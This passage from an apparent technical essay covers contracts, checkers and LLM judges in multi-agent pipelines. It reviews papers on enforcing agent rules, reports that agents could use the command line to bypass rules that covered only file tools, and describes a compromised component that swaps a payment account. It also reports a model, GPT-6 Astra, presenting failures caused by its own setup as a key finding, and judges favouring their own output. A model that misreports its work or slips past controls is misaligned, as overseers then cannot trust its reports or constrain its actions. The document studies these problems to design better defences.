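Several recent papers propose contracts for agents, but the contracts specify different things. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) has the simplest version, which lists a role's name, the artifacts it needs and the artifacts it must produce. A reviewer, for example, must produce a review log. Such a contract prevents a stage from starting without its inputs, but a log that approves a faulty patch still satisfies it.

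*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (2025) adds conditions on the content of inputs and outputs. If an output fails, the model tries again with a history of its earlier errors to avoid repeating them. If the retries also fail, the system continues with "best-effort" output. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but in a pipeline the next stage receives an output that failed its check, and that stage's own check may depend on valid input.

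Code may also enforce only part of a written contract. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) therefore distinguishes the contract that a model call needs from the one that its program implements. Each constraint has one of three levels of assurance, from "prompt-only" through "code-checked" to "capability-bound". For example, the rule that the web shop's agent must not edit existing tests is prompt-only if the scaffold only tells the agent about it. The rule is code-checked if the scaffold compares the files afterwards, and capability-bound if the agent has no permission to write to those files.

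Even a capability-bound rule fails if the agent has another way to do the same thing. In *Harnessing Agent Skills*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how agent systems control skills, which are reusable packages of instructions. When they applied their design to two existing systems, their checks showed that an agent could use the command line to bypass rules that covered only the file tools. They also compared eight systems with their design. Of the 15 responsibilities they rated as only partly met or not established, 14 concerned recording evidence and learning from it.

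*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) covers sequences of actions. Its contracts pair an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent's tool calls over time. For example, if a policy service supplies valid authorization data, the agent must keep any refunds within the authorized limit. If a rule requires a response to an event, the contract stays open until the response comes.

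The paper calls a contract consistent if at least one behaviour satisfies it, which is a weaker test than FCP's search for contradictions. FCP's checkout rules conflict only for orders around $50, so a run with a $10 order satisfies them all and the contract counts as consistent. To find such conflicts, a developer would also have to look for individual inputs that have no acceptable output.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a security paper, has the closest match to the six entries above. Each contract lists assumptions, guarantees, fields to preserve and permitted transformations. The transformations matter because a stage often has a good reason to change a value. Suppose a gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9" and the next component replaces that name with a bank account number. An attacker who controls that component can insert their own account number and sign the result. The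 signature is genuine, but it shows only which component produced the payment. *CONTINUITY* also requires a signed record from a trusted directory that links this merchant to this account.

Zheng and Yang tested their system on 2,560 attacks in which the attacker controlled the model. None caused a harmful action, while the best incomplete version allowed harmful actions in 65.6% of attacks. The full system also completed all 700 ordinary tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones to a person. Producing, checking and carrying out an action took a median of about 7 milliseconds. Zheng and Yang wrote both the attacks and the defence, and describe the results as a conformance test rather than an estimate of real-world risk. Every check still passes if the directory lists the wrong account or the user asks for the wrong payment.

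### What checking each stage gains

Errors compound across the stages of a pipeline. Suppose a pipeline has 20 stages, each produces a faulty artifact 5% of the time, and any fault spoils the final result. Without checks, 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of final results are correct.

Now add a checker that catches 80% of faults and rejects 2% of correct artifacts, and let the scaffold repeat a stage until its output passes. As before, p is the chance that an attempt is correct, α the rate of missed faults and β the rate of false alarms. The chance that an attempt passes is

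s = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.941.

An artifact that has passed is correct with probability

r = p(1 − β) / s = 0.931 / 0.941 = 0.989.

All n stages are correct with probability rⁿ. Each stage takes 1/s attempts on average, so the pipeline takes n/s stage runs on average. With n = 20, all stages are correct 81% of the time, and the pipeline takes about 21 stage runs.

If the scaffold checks only the final result and restarts the whole pipeline after a rejection, the same formulas apply with pⁿ in place of p. The chance that a complete run passes is 0.358 × 0.98 + 0.642 × 0.2 = 0.480. Of the results that pass, 73% are correct, and the pipeline needs about 42 stage runs (20 / 0.480).

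The calculation so far assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any fault. Suppose instead that half of all faults are misreadings that the checker also makes, and so never catches. If it still catches 80% of the others, α rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

| Where the scaffold checks | Correct results | Stage runs | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36% | 20 | 0 |
| After each stage | 81% | 21 | 21 |
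| Only at the end | 73% | 42 | 2 |
| After each stage, half of faults shared | 53% | 21 | 21 |
| Only at the end, half of faults shared | 52% | 30 | 1.5 |

With shared misreadings, checking every stage saves work but barely improves the result. Better checking of the other faults would not help much either. Even if the checker caught every other fault and raised no false alarms, only (0.95 / 0.975)²⁰, or 59%, of accepted results would be correct, wherever it ran its checks. Raising that share requires a different source of information, such as the user's answer to a question.

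The advantage of 81% over 73% also depends on the assumption that the final checker catches 80% of bad results, however many faults they contain. If it had a separate 80% chance of catching each fault, it would catch runs with several faults more often. Checking only at the end would then also give 81%, but would take 46 stage runs.

The number of checks matters if each one takes a lot of work. Checking every stage and checking only the final result take the same total work if one check, including the final one, takes as much work as 1.07 stage runs. Above that, checking every stage takes more. Necula's validator takes four times as much work as a compiler pass, well above this point, although compiler passes are also wrong far less than 5% of the time.

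All these figures assume that faults in different stages are independent, that the checker's mistakes are independent too, and that each retry has a fresh 95% chance of success. The last assumption is the most doubtful. A model that misinterprets the task may get a stage wrong on every attempt. A scaffold with no limit on retries will then repeat the stage until the checker misses the fault, which takes five attempts on average. If all faults were like this, the share of correct results would fall back to 36%.

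Ending the run at the first rejection avoids this, but about 70% of runs would then end without an answer, while 24% would finish with a correct result and 6% with a wrong one. False alarms would cause some of the loss. At a rate of 2% at each of 20 stages, they stop a third of the runs in which every artifact is correct. A reasonable compromise is to retry a few times and then ask a person.

### Judges for plans and other open-ended work

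For some artifacts, such as research plans, a model's judgement may be the only automatic check beyond checking the format. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

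The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would make the same choice in 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and almost all the models scored within the range expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the best models on general benchmarks for agents.

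Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. In those 18, both proposals answer the same question, so the task resembles that of a judge in a pipeline choosing between plans for one request. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing proposals for the same question pay too much attention to how directly a proposal answers it. Eighteen pairs are too few to establish a rate, but these results give no reason to trust such a judge.

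TASTE measures choices between two proposals, so its scores do not translate directly into values of α and β. But by the formula for r, a judge that was right 60% of the time about both good and bad artifacts would raise the share of correct results in the 20-stage pipeline from 36% to 50%, and increase the number of stage runs from 20 to 34. A judge that guessed at random would leave the share at 36% and double the stage runs to 40.

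Judges also tend to favour their own work, which makes their mistakes less independent of the producer's. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard for employees on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model that reviews its own plan may therefore approve it even when it can compare it with a better one.

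Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own answers and sometimes increased it. Feng's *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) found that stronger models are more accurate judges overall, but overestimate their own accuracy and do particularly badly when their own answer is wrong, which is when a pipeline most needs the judge. Disguising who wrote an answer made judges more accurate, though not every method worked. A scaffold can try this with little extra work, or use a judge from another company, but neither would remove a misreading that both models share.

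### When a stage is worth checking

Let k be the cost of a check, c the cost of repeating the stage, and L the cost of letting a fault through, including wasted later work and any harm from a wrong result. A check pays for itself if

(1 − p)(1 − α)L > k + pβc.

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. The right side is the cost of the check plus the cost of repeating correct work after a false alarm. The formula leaves out the cost of repeating faulty work, which is small compared with L when many stages follow.

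With the error rates used above, a check that costs a tenth as much as a stage run is worthwhile if a missed fault costs at least as much as three stage runs. A check that costs as much as four stage runs is worthwhile only if a missed fault costs at least as much as 100. An expensive check can be justified for an early requirement, because every later stage depends on it, or for an action that nobody can undo, such as a payment. A check on such an action is easy to justify if it takes only milliseconds.

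A separate check adds little if a later one would catch the same fault with little effort and identify its source. For example, if a patch calls a function that does not exist, the first test run will usually reveal it. A check is also hardly worth the effort when the producer is rarely wrong or the checker is likely to make the same mistakes.

Simple gates can be valuable even in open-ended work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. Astra allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Deciding whether an experiment is interesting takes judgement, but a few lines of code could have counted the empty answers and stopped the pipeline before it wrote the report.
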